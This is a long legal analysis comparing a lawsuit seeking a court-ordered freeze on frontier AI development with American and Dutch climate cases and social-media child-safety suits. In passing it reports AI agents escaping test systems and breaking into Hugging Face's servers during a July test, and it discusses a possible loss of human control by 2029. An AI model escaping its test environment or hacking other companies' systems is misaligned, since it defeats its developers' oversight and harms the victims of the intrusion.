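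California's own suit looks much more like the ones that succeeded. Bonta filed it on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He is suing OpenAI, the company with the worst record of escapes, on the public's behalf under the section of the Civil Code that lets officials abate a nuisance. If he wins, a judge could order OpenAI to seal its test systems and pay for the damage its agents did.

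## American climate lawsuits against energy companies

In July 2004 eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five of the country's largest electricity producers in a federal court in New York. They asked the judge to cap each company's carbon dioxide emissions and then lower the cap by a set percentage every year for at least a decade, and they did not seek money. Few American plaintiffs have asked a court for anything closer to the AI freeze, which would also be a court-ordered limit. The US Supreme Court ruled against the 2004 plaintiffs in 2011, and since then the cities and states suing energy companies have mostly sought compensation.

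### A cap on power plants

The plaintiffs in *Connecticut v. American Electric Power* relied mainly on the federal common law of public nuisance, rules that federal judges had developed for pollution crossing state lines. They estimated that the five companies emitted 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about 10 percent of human-caused emissions in the United States and 2.5 percent worldwide.

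The trial judge dismissed the case in 2005 as a political question, a dispute the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. She reasoned that a court could not choose a cap without first weighing the climate against energy supply, the economy and foreign policy.

A federal appeals court reversed her decision in September 2009. It treated the case as an ordinary nuisance suit, which the plaintiffs could bring without waiting for the government to work out a comprehensive climate policy. The court also noted that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not yet limited greenhouse gases from power plants, so no regulation blocked the suit.

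The plaintiffs had an old precedent for a numerical cap. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia could stop two smelters just over the Tennessee border from ruining its forests and crops with sulphur fumes. In 1915 the Court limited one of them to 20 tons of sulphur a day in the growing season and 40 tons a day the rest of the year, and appointed an inspector. The freeze plaintiffs could cite this as proof that judges can cap an industrial activity and check the result, although in that case the damage to the trees was already visible.

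The Supreme Court ended the power plant case in June 2011. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion relied on displacement, the rule that a federal statute ends federal judges' power to make law on the same subject. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA limit emissions from power plants, and the Court had held in 2007 that carbon dioxide is a pollutant under the act. The EPA had set no limits for these plants, but that made no difference because Congress had given the decision to the agency. A state that disliked the agency's choice could challenge it in court.

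Ginsburg also explained why an agency is better suited than a judge to capping emissions. An agency can commission studies, gather experts and invite comments on a draft rule, while a judge depends on the evidence the parties bring. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another, so companies in different districts could face different caps. If plaintiffs could sue these five companies, they could also sue thousands of other emitters.

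A law firm's note to clients, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in AEP v. Connecticut* (2011), described the ruling as a strong message that federal courts are not the place to decide how to address global warming. That was a fair reading, but the justices left open a claim under state nuisance law because neither side had briefed it. The plaintiffs dropped the case rather than pursue that claim.

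### From caps to compensation

Asking for money did not guarantee that a case would go ahead. In *People v. General Motors* (2007), California sought damages from six carmakers for the harm their vehicles' emissions were doing to the state. A federal judge dismissed the claim as a political question because he would have had to decide what level of emissions was unreasonable before he could award damages.

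The Alaskan village of Kivalina then sued about two dozen energy companies. Sea ice had protected its roughly 400 residents from winter storms, and as the ice shrank they needed to move, at a cost of up to $400 million. A federal appeals court ruled against the village in 2012, reasoning that if the Clean Air Act displaced federal nuisance claims for injunctions, it also displaced those for damages.

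Starting in 2017, a new group of plaintiffs sued in state courts under state law, with claims including nuisance, trespass and failure to warn. Their complaints focused less on emissions and more on deception. They alleged that the oil companies had learned from their own scientists what burning fossil fuels would do, but had spent decades telling the public that the science was uncertain. The plaintiffs took this approach from the tobacco cases. More than two dozen such claims now depend on one Supreme Court ruling, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

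The plaintiffs focus on deception because a judge can decide whether a company lied about its product without deciding how much carbon dioxide is too much. The oil companies answer that a large enough damages award would change how much oil they produce, whatever the plaintiffs call their claim. This argument has some merit, since the cities are asking for the cost of climate change and not just the cost of misleading advertisements.

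### Six years of argument over which court

San Mateo County, Marin County and the city of Imperial Beach filed the first of these suits in California in July 2017. San Francisco and Oakland followed that September. The companies removed all of them to federal court, where two judges in San Francisco disagreed about how to handle them.

Judge Vince Chhabria sent the cases before him back to state court but let the companies appeal, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported. Judge William Alsup kept the San Francisco and Oakland cases in federal court, held a five-hour tutorial on climate science, and then dismissed them. He wrote that the problem deserved "a solution on a more vast scale" than a nuisance case could provide. In 2020 an appeals court rejected the companies' main arguments for federal jurisdiction in both sets of cases.

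The dispute over which courts should hear the cases lasted so long because the oil companies could keep appealing. A defendant normally can't appeal an order that returns a case to state court, but Congress allows it if the defendant says it was acting for a federal officer. The oil companies made that claim because they had drilled on federal land and supplied fuel to the military. In *BP v. Baltimore* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a company using this exception can also appeal on all its other grounds for being in federal court. Several appeals courts then had to reconsider the cases. For most of them, the dispute ended only in April 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear further appeals on the question.

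Several of the AI developers have sold their services to the US military, so they could try the same exception. The argument would be weak in the freeze suit, since nobody has suggested that the government ordered OpenAI's July test, but it might still be enough for an appeal. A state judge cannot act on a removed case until it comes back, and the federal judge may keep it during the appeal. Boulder avoided this delay, unlike the California counties, because a federal judge in Colorado refused to hold its case back, according to Bond Case Briefs' *County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy USA, Inc* (2025).

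A county that wants money for a sea wall can wait six years, though it may have to borrow in the meantime. For the freeze plaintiffs, a delay that long would be almost as bad as losing, because a judge ruling in 2032 could hardly order five companies to go back to the models they had in November 2026.

### Honolulu and Boulder

Honolulu sued a group of oil companies in 2020. In October 2023, the Hawaii Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed, making Honolulu the first of these plaintiffs to win a ruling from a state's highest court. The court reasoned that the Clean Air Act had displaced the federal common law of pollution, so federal common law could no longer override a state claim. It also accepted that Honolulu was not trying to control emissions, because the companies could avoid further liability by telling the truth about their products, without limiting their oil sales. The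 US Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2025.

The Colorado Supreme Court reached a similar result in May 2025, in a suit the city and county of Boulder filed against ExxonMobil and Suncor seven years earlier. The vote was 5–2, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that supports the companies' position. Boulder's case is somewhat riskier than Honolulu's because it covers the production of fossil fuels as well as misleading statements about them. In their petition to the US Supreme Court, quoted by Courthouse News, the companies argued that Boulder "cannot make energy policy for the entire country".

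Trial judges elsewhere have agreed with the companies. Judges in Maryland and New Jersey dismissed suits by Baltimore and the state of New Jersey because they thought the plaintiffs were really trying to regulate global emissions.

Honolulu's best argument is that it does not want to control what the energy companies make. The freeze plaintiffs can't use this argument, because they do want to control what AI companies make, and better warnings would not satisfy them. Their advantage is that AI companies have no federal statute to rely on in the way Exxon relies on the Clean Air Act.

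### California's suit in San Francisco

California's own climate case is pending in the same court as the freeze suit. In September 2023 the state sued Exxon Mobil, Shell, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, BP and their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, according to *The AG's case against the "Big 5" oil companies*, by the state's co-counsel, Lieff Cabraser. California's claims include public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which it uses mainly against misleading statements. The state asks for penalties and a fund to pay for climate damage, but it has not asked the judge to make the companies produce less oil.

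Judge Ethan Schulman, who is hearing this case and the suits by California's cities and counties, ruled in October 2024 that the companies had to face them in California. He relied on the companies' "extensive contacts" with the state, according to ESG Dive. SpaceX is the only defendant in the freeze lawsuit based outside California. If it also objected to being sued there, the same reasoning would probably defeat the objection.

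Schulman also rejected a motion under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a defendant seek early dismissal of a suit that targets its speech on a public issue. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he applied an exemption for commercial speech. AI companies could file the same motion by arguing that code and model output are speech. The commercial exemption fits petrol advertisements better than research, so the nonprofits might have to rely on a separate exemption for suits brought in the public interest. Even a failed motion would be useful to the companies, because filing one normally halts discovery.

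Then, in April 2026, Schulman paused all the climate cases until the US Supreme Court rules on Boulder's (Clark and von Kaenel, 2026, *California judge pauses climate lawsuits against oil and gas industry*). He wrote, in the ruling quoted by the Climate Litigation Database, that the decision would probably come within a reasonable time and that waiting would not cause the plaintiffs "irreparable harm". If the AI companies asked for a similar pause, the nonprofits would have a much stronger argument against it than the cities did, because their whole case is that the harm from waiting could be irreversible.

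### Boulder at the US Supreme Court

In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to consider, in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), whether federal law rules out state claims over injuries from greenhouse gases that cross state and national borders. The justices added the question of whether they had the power to decide the case yet. They heard argument on 5 October and had not ruled by early December. A decision was expected by June 2027, according to Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026).

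The companies' two main arguments were that the Clean Air Act overrides Boulder's claims and, much more broadly, that the structure of the Constitution prevents a state from applying its law to pollution from outside its borders, even without a statute. Most of the justices seemed sceptical of Boulder's case, according to Roll Call, and Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly said that the Court's precedents make interstate pollution a federal matter.

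They were also uneasy about the constitutional argument. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Elena Kagan asked what text, support and precedent it had. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people can already sue in their own state over harmful conduct in another, such as throwing a rock over the border. Questions at oral argument don't reliably predict votes, but a ruling for the companies on the narrower ground looks more likely than one on the broader ground.

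A ruling based on the Clean Air Act would hardly affect the freeze suit, because the act does not mention AI, but a ruling based on the Constitution could give the AI companies a new defence, since their models also have effects in every state. The companies would still have to show that the rule covered more than pollution and that it applied to work done inside California.

One exchange at the Supreme Court resembled the AI companies' situation. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* discusses the withdrawal as a possible problem for the federal government's argument. The administration was telling the justices that the Clean Air Act left no room for states while the EPA was disclaiming authority under the act. Sarah Harris, who argued for the administration, said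 that states could not use their own law to fill a gap in a federal area. Neil Gorsuch pointed to the EPA's decisions and wondered whether "nobody can sue at all". Harris replied that Congress had already addressed the matter in its renewable fuel rules.

In a case about AI, the administration might repeat Harris's point about gaps, but the point would be weaker because the climate case at least involves a statute to interpret. The AI companies might add that a freeze would interfere with foreign policy towards China. The oil companies also make a foreign-affairs argument, but Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) describes that doctrine as controversial and mostly moribund.

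The justices may not decide these questions. Boulder's case has not gone to trial, and the Court can generally review only final state court decisions. Boulder also argues that it could not have met the federal standing rules, according to Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority*. Liberal and conservative justices asked about the Court's power to decide the case, and Ketanji Brown Jackson suggested waiting until the state courts had finished. Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so a 4–4 tie is also possible, which would leave Colorado's ruling in force without setting a national precedent. The Supreme Court could more readily review a freeze, because an order to stop developing models would injure the companies immediately.

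### Attempts to shield the oil companies

The oil companies have also relied on political support. In April 2025 the Justice Department sued Hawaii and Michigan to stop them from suing oil companies, which neither state had yet done. Both states then sued the companies anyway. In June 2025, sixteen Republican attorneys general asked the department to support a liability shield modelled on the 2005 law that protects the gun industry. In September 2026, three weeks before the Boulder argument, Republicans in Congress introduced bills to protect the companies. Legislators in Utah and Oklahoma have proposed state versions.

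New York tried to avoid the problems of litigation by passing the Climate Change Superfund Act, which would have collected $75 billion from fossil fuel companies to pay for adapting to climate change. The federal government objected, and in September 2026 a second federal judge agreed that the state had exceeded its authority, according to Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again*. Taking a policy problem to a state legislature instead of the courts may therefore not help. AI companies would probably argue that a state law freezing their work also exceeded the state's authority.

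### No win at trial so far

As of early December 2026, no American climate suit against an energy company had won damages or a court order at trial. The only major one to reach trial was a securities fraud case in which New York's attorney general accused Exxon of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. A judge ruled for Exxon in December 2019 after a trial of about three weeks, but added that nothing in his decision excused the company from responsibility for climate change.

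In July, Yoder (2026) described scores of climate cases as "creeping toward trial" in *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'*. A Washington state judge has set a February 2028 trial date for two cases brought by Native American tribes, after the companies asked for October 2029, according to Law360's *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits*.

The largest claim to advance this autumn was in Oregon, where Multnomah County (2026), which includes Portland, is seeking more than $51 billion over harms such as the extreme heat of 2021. On 2 November, three and a half years after the county filed, Judge Adele Ridenour denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss. She let the county's nuisance, negligence, fraud and trespass claims go forward and rejected the argument that the case was a political question.

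In July, another Washington judge refused to dismiss a suit over the death of one woman, Juliana Leon, in the same heat wave. Law360's *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death* reports that the judge distinguished it from the cities' cases and did not accept that the family was trying to regulate global emissions. A suit by Hugging Face for the cost of the July break-in would have the same advantage, because it would involve one victim, one event and a sum of money, and the judge would not have to decide how capable AI should become.

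Novel theories have done less well. Michigan alleged that oil companies had kept prices high by conspiring to delay the switch to cleaner energy. *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026) reported that a federal court dismissed the case in September because it was not convinced that a conspiracy had directly caused the overcharges. To prove such a claim, a state has to show what the market would have looked like if the companies had behaved differently. The freeze plaintiffs have a similar problem, except that they have to predict what the AI companies' future models would do.

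### The 2011 reasoning applied to AI

The 2011 decision rested on displacement. Displacement applies only to law made by federal judges, so it does not bar the freeze plaintiffs' claim, which relies on a California statute. To defeat a state claim, a company has to show preemption, which generally requires clearer evidence than displacement does that Congress meant to override the states. No federal statute gives an agency control over frontier AI the way the Clean Air Act gives the EPA control over power plants. If Congress passed such a statute, the AI companies' position could improve quickly, depending on what the statute said about state law.

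Ginsburg's comments on the limits of judges are a much bigger problem for the plaintiffs. They describe well the difficulties a California court would face, though they do not bind it on a state claim. A judge in San Francisco can appoint a neutral expert, as federal judges can, but cannot run a research programme or consult the whole industry on a draft.

The freeze is simpler than the emissions cap in one respect. The judge in the power plant case would have had to choose a starting level for each company and a rate of reduction for every year after that. The nonprofits have already chosen to hold each company's AI at its 12 November level, with no improvement allowed. That is still a policy choice, and the companies will ask why the judge should prefer it to slow growth with compulsory testing. The freeze would also be far harder to enforce than the emissions cap, because power companies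 already measured their carbon dioxide in tons and there is no comparable unit for what an AI model can do.

Inconsistent orders are less of a concern in the AI case, because only a few companies can build frontier AI, while thousands emit carbon dioxide in large quantities. The nonprofits have sued five of those AI developers before one judge. An order against the five would also cover a far larger share of the disputed activity than an order against the power companies, which accounted for 2.5 percent of world emissions, so it is easier to argue that a freeze would achieve something even with some developers left out.

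The nonprofits' best argument is that a judge who turned them away could not send them to any agency with the power to halt a training run. In the climate case, Ginsburg could tell the states to ask the EPA for a rule and sue if they disliked the answer. The appeals court thought in 2009 that plaintiffs with a real nuisance should not have to wait for the government to produce a policy. The Supreme Court reversed it because Congress had already assigned the job to an agency, which Congress has not done for AI.

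But that gets the plaintiffs only a hearing on whether there is a nuisance. The sulphur limit in *Tennessee Copper* targeted the fumes that were killing Georgia's trees, whereas a freeze would cover far more than the agents that did the hacking.

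## Dutch climate lawsuits for orders to cut emissions

Two Dutch environmental groups have won court orders to cut emissions by a fixed amount by a fixed date, which American climate plaintiffs have not. Urgenda, a foundation, won its order against the Dutch state in 2015 and kept it through two appeals. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, won a similar order against Shell in 2021 and lost it in 2024. Both groups wanted to prevent future harm and did not ask for damages, which makes their cases unusually similar to the freeze suit.

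### Urgenda and the 25 percent order

Urgenda asked the courts to order the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40 percent, or at least 25 percent, from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. In June 2015 a district court in The Hague ordered the 25 percent cut. It relied on the duty of care in Dutch civil law, an unwritten obligation not to carelessly expose other people to danger. An appeals court upheld the order in 2018 but based it on the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) agreed.

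The convention protects life and family life, and a state that knows of a "real and immediate risk" to either must take suitable steps against it. The Dutch judges held that the harm does not have to be certain, and that a risk can be immediate even if the harm is decades away, as long as it directly threatens the people concerned. This test is easier to meet than the one in California's nuisance law, which calls for harm that is at least probable or imminent. But the Dutch state accepted the climate science, so the judges did not have to resolve a dispute about whether the danger was real.

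The state argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter and that other countries would go on polluting. The Supreme Court replied that "no reduction is negligible", because every ton uses up part of the limited amount the world can still emit before it passes a given temperature. The judges added that accepting the state's argument would let any country excuse itself by pointing to the others.

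The figure of 25 percent came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. Its scenario for keeping warming below 2°C required developed countries as a group to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020. That range was not legally binding, but governments had endorsed it at successive climate conferences. The Netherlands had aimed for 30 percent until 2011, and it never properly explained why 20 percent had become enough. The court therefore held the state to the bottom of the range, while warning that judges should set such a minimum only in "clear-cut cases". It left the choice of measures to the government and parliament.

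According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, the government responded by closing one coal plant about four years early, doubling the year's green energy subsidies to €4 billion and, from 2022, limiting the remaining coal plants to 35 percent of their earlier emissions. It dropped the coal limit in June 2022, when Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe. The Netherlands met the 25 percent target in 2020, helped greatly by the pandemic and a mild winter, but International IDEA reports that emissions then rose back above the target level.

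The order in the Urgenda case gave the Dutch state more than five years to comply, and the government left much of the work until the end of that period. The freeze plaintiffs want an order that would take effect immediately.

Dutch judges have continued to issue such orders against the state. In January 2026, Greenpeace won a case on behalf of the residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. *Historic victory* (Wensing, 2026), the group's announcement, said the court had found national climate policy inadequate. The state appealed and asked to suspend its obligation to draft binding national targets in the meantime. In November, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the appeals court had refused.

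### The order against Shell

Milieudefensie and several other groups sued Shell in 2019. In May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered the company to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. This was the first ruling to require a private company to reduce its effect on the climate, according to *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell's duty to slash emissions* (Clark, 2026). The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations and from customers burning its fuel, which make up around 90 percent of the total, according to *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (Insurance Journal, 2026). Shell had to achieve the cut in its own operations but only make a serious effort to reduce its customers' emissions.

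The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) held that companies like Shell, which have contributed significantly to climate change and can help limit it, must reduce their emissions even where no statute requires it. It also rejected Shell's argument that only legislators could decide the matter. The European Union had passed many climate laws, but none freed companies that complied from any further duty.

The court nevertheless dismissed every claim. It rejected the claim over Shell's own operations because a Dutch judge can forbid a future breach only if one is threatened, and Shell had already promised a larger cut than Milieudefensie was asking for. By the end of 2023, Shell had reduced those emissions by 31 percent from 2016 levels, against a target of 50 percent by 2030. Milieudefensie pointed out that Shell had weakened its targets before, but the judges did not think that made a breach likely.

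### No agreed figure for one company

The 45 percent cut in the 2021 order was a global average across all countries and industries. The appeals judges accepted that average but could not determine from it how much Shell should cut. They noted that if a factory switches from another company's coal to Shell's gas, Shell's reported emissions rise, but global emissions may fall because gas does less damage than coal. A company that sells no coal might therefore need a different target from the average.

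The judges then looked for a figure specific to oil and gas. The experts' estimates of the cuts needed by 2030 ranged from 28.5 to 51.7 percent for oil and from 30.1 to 50.5 percent for gas, even after Milieudefensie converted them to a common starting year. Between 2021 and 2023, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, had lowered its figure for oil from 35 to 28 percent and raised its figure for gas from 18 to 23 percent. The court refused to bind one company to a forecast that kept changing.

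Urgenda had won an order for the lowest cut in a range. Milieudefensie had asked for a 25 percent cut as a fallback, which was below all the experts' converted figures, and the court could perhaps have ordered it. But Shell disputed the conversion, and the agency's latest figure for gas was below 25 percent, so the parties did not agree even on a minimum.

Milieudefensie also invoked the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a danger does not justify ignoring it. The court answered that the uncertainty was about which standard applied to Shell, not about the effects of carbon dioxide, and that the principle did not allow a judge to create a standard.

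### Whether rivals would sell the same fuel

Shell's other successful argument was that its customers would buy their fuel elsewhere. About two-thirds of the customer emissions it reports come from oil and gas that other companies produce and Shell resells. Shell could have obeyed the 2021 order by reselling less, and the producers would have found another middleman. Its economist cited the 2001 collapse of Enron, a large energy trader, which affected the oil market for only a few months before other traders took over its business.

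Milieudefensie's experts cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels. It estimated that the world would burn 0.2 to 0.6 of a barrel less for each barrel the country did not produce, because rivals would replace only some of the lost supply. The judges did not dismiss this research, but they said it concerned a limit on *production* across a large country, and that Milieudefensie had not shown that a limit on one company's *sales* would have the same effect. They also found the argument that an order might discourage other companies from investing in fossil fuels too speculative.

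This is consistent with the Supreme Court's remark about negligible reductions. Any cut in total carbon dioxide emissions helps the climate, but total emissions may not fall if Shell sells less fuel, because other companies could sell it instead.

### The appeal and the newer suit

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. The court reviews only whether the appeals judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons, as Shell notes in its statement. Milieudefensie (2026) said after the hearing that there was a solid legal basis for a specific percentage cut in emissions. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell considers a binding target "ineffective and counter-productive". Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts an opinion from an independent legal adviser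 to the court by the end of March 2027 and a judgment between April and September.

Milieudefensie has sued Shell again. The new case concerns Shell's plans to produce more gas and keep oil production steady, and Milieudefensie says the company has an interest in 700 untapped fields, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New lawsuit against Shell as oil and gas giant takes step* (2026). The group wants a court to stop Shell from developing new fields. Such an order would avoid much of the trouble with the first case, because it would limit production instead of resale and a judge would not need to calculate a percentage. The appeals court also suggested in 2024 that new fields might conflict with Shell's duty, though it did not have to decide that question.

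A ban on new fields is close to a freeze because Shell could keep pumping from its existing fields, much as the AI companies could keep selling their existing models. If Milieudefensie wins, the freeze plaintiffs will have a better foreign example than either of the earlier Dutch cases.

### Where a judge would find the limit for AI

A California judge would have even less basis for setting a limit than the Dutch judges had. The IPCC has spent decades linking emissions to temperatures and temperatures to harm. No scientific body has established a level of AI capability above which disaster becomes likely. The nearest equivalent to the IPCC's work, the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on risks but does not recommend policies. The plaintiffs use the day they filed as their baseline. They can argue that a freeze, unlike the order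 against Shell, does not require a judge to work out one company's share of a worldwide cut, but that doesn't explain why no increase should be allowed.

The companies' own rules might give a court a better standard to enforce. The Dutch state's abandoned target of a 30 percent cut counted against it, and California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. If a company had promised not to train a certain kind of model without particular safeguards, a judge could ask why it had gone ahead without them. But an order based on those promises would let development continue once the safeguards were in place. Promises can also protect a defendant, as Shell's did, and OpenAI's pause in training might protect it in the same way.

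The judge would not need a scientific standard to set a limit on hacking, because nobody may break into another company's servers and the limit would be zero. An order to prevent break-ins could resemble Urgenda's, with the judge setting the result and the company choosing how to achieve it. A judge could also require an assessment instead of a limit. In June 2026 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' use of oil and gas, according to Sarliève (2026), in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*. A court might similarly require an AI developer to assess what its next model could do before training it.

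The plaintiffs will probably rely on precaution for the rest of their case. A Dutch court would take that argument seriously when deciding whether the companies have a duty to act, but under the appeals court's reasoning, the argument would not establish what limit to set.

### Whether stopping five developers reduces the risk

The AI companies are more like oil producers than resellers. If OpenAI stopped developing its next model, a competitor would need researchers, chips and money to build its own, because it could not buy the unfinished model from a wholesaler. Under a freeze on five companies, their engineers and investors could still move to developers outside the order. Those developers would probably replace only part of the halted work, as in the research on American oil, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

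How much that matters depends on the harm. Accidents like the July break-in add up roughly as emissions do. If one company stops running dangerous tests, fewer are run overall, because its rivals have no reason to run them instead. The Dutch Supreme Court's reasoning about small reductions applies well here, and a developer could not excuse its own carelessness by pointing to someone else's.

Loss of human control is different because a single system might be enough to cause it. If the five companies would otherwise build such a system in January 2029, and a developer outside the order is a year behind, stopping the five would delay the danger by a year rather than remove five-sixths of it. The delay would be somewhat longer if the outsider had been learning from their work. The plaintiffs can fairly say that a year is valuable if researchers use it to find better methods of control, or governments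 use it to reach an agreement. They would still need evidence of how far behind other developers are, and an answer to the objection that those developers may be less careful.

The plaintiffs might add that a freeze in California would encourage other countries to act. The Dutch appeals judges rejected a similar argument about investors, and a California judge may also want evidence that other countries would follow.

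### Differences between Dutch and California law

Dutch law made both climate cases much easier to bring. A foundation or association there can sue to protect the similar interests of other people if its articles of association cover those interests. It does not need to have lost anything itself, whereas the four American nonprofits need a loss of their own. In the Shell case, however, the district court let the groups represent only people in the Netherlands, not the whole world's population.

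The 2026 lawsuit relies on a narrower duty than the Dutch cases. Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code covers conduct that breaches unwritten standards of proper behaviour, which judges work out from sources that include legislation, fundamental rights and expert reports. Public nuisance law and the unfairness tests under California's Unfair Competition Law give California judges less discretion.

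Human rights law made the largest difference. The Dutch Constitution requires judges to apply the European Convention on Human Rights, which can require a government to protect people from danger. Dutch judges may also use the values behind those rights to decide what a company owes the public. The US Constitution mostly restrains the government and rarely requires it to protect anyone from a private company, so the freeze plaintiffs have no similar right to rely on.

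The Dutch judges also gave weight to nonbinding international guidelines on business conduct, noting that Shell had endorsed them. A court taking that approach could use the White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September to help define the companies' duty of care. In California, the plaintiffs could offer the accord as evidence of what the two companies consider responsible, but breaking it would not by itself make their conduct unlawful.

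## Child-safety lawsuits against social media companies

On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million for misleading people about the dangers children faced on Facebook and Instagram. The next day, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for one young woman's mental health problems. By the end of August, a judge had ordered Meta to change its platforms for children in New Mexico, and the company had agreed to make changes in 47 states. These remedies covered the design of the product, whereas the tobacco suits mostly changed how companies advertised cigarettes.

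Some of the people behind the freeze suit first worked on children's safety on social media. Matthew Platkin, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, was New Jersey's attorney general when the state sued Meta in October 2023. Heat Initiative, one of the four nonprofits, campaigns for safeguards like those the New Mexico judge ordered.

### How plaintiffs got past Section 230

For years, most lawsuits over what children saw online failed early because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the website. Courts applied the same rule to many other claims, so parents usually couldn't sue a platform for showing their daughter posts that encouraged self-harm.

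*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) gave plaintiffs a way around this. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. Three young people in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at high speed, shortly after one of them opened the filter. A federal appeals court let the parents sue because their claim concerned a feature Snap had built, which Snap could have removed without checking or deleting anyone's posts.

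Other families then sued over the design of social media. They argued that endless scrolling, autoplay, frequent notifications and public counts of likes kept children using the apps compulsively, and that weak age checks let in children who were too young. This argument is harder to make than the one about the speed filter, because an endless feed would not hold anyone's attention without posts in it. The companies therefore say that any harm comes from other people's posts. The plaintiffs reply that a child who would have stopped after ten videos watches two hundred because of how the company presents them.

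In late 2023, two California judges considered much the same allegations and disagreed about where to draw the line between design and publishing. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated state cases in Los Angeles, let families sue for negligence over the companies' design choices. She reasoned that features such as endless scrolling could harm a child whatever the videos were about. She dismissed the strict product liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness, because she thought that doctrine fitted physical goods better than apps.

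Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, considered each feature separately. This table shows some of her conclusions.

| Families could sue over | Section 230 blocked claims over |
|---|---|
| Ineffective parental controls | No default limit on time spent |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | No automatic block at night or during school |
| Weak age checks | A feed that never ends |
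| Accounts that are difficult to delete | Algorithms that select posts to keep users engaged |
| Appearance-altering filters without labels | Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers |

Under her ruling, a child could sue a company for not offering a time limit but not for failing to impose one. She reasoned that a company can add an optional tool without changing what it publishes, while a compulsory limit would stop it from showing posts at certain times. She also let families claim that the companies should have warned them about the features in the right-hand column.

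The First Amendment blocked some claims but caused the plaintiffs fewer problems. Gonzalez Rogers held that it protects the timing of notifications about a platform's own material. The companies' position improved in 2024, when the US Supreme Court wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform expresses itself by selecting and arranging other people's posts.

That argument can backfire. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a choking challenge that TikTok had recommended to the girl. A federal appeals court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, Section 230 does not cover them, because they are not information provided by someone else. Another appeals court refused to follow that approach in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), so a platform's protection still depends partly on where it is sued.

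AI developers would have difficulty using Section 230 in the freeze suit, because an AI agent that breaks into a server is running commands the model wrote, not publishing a user's post. The families' cases are still instructive, because their lawyers got to a jury by reframing their claims around particular features that the companies could change.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Kuhl's first trial was a bellwether, an early case that helps both sides judge what the remaining cases are worth. The plaintiff, known in court papers as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old Californian who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said compulsive use had contributed to her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. Snap and TikTok settled with her before trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants.

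The jurors had to decide whether the companies had been careless in designing their platforms and whether this carelessness had been a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Kuhl told them not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos. Meta's lawyers argued that K.G.M.'s problems came from a difficult home life. YouTube's lawyers compared its service to television and disputed that she was addicted to it.

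Her lawyers used internal documents to show that Meta had wanted users younger than its official minimum age of 13. According to a 2018 presentation, to win over teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Mark Zuckerberg testified in person, but the jurors did not find him credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. Mark Lanier, who questioned him for K.G.M., thought the questioning had worked because it caught a well-prepared witness off guard.

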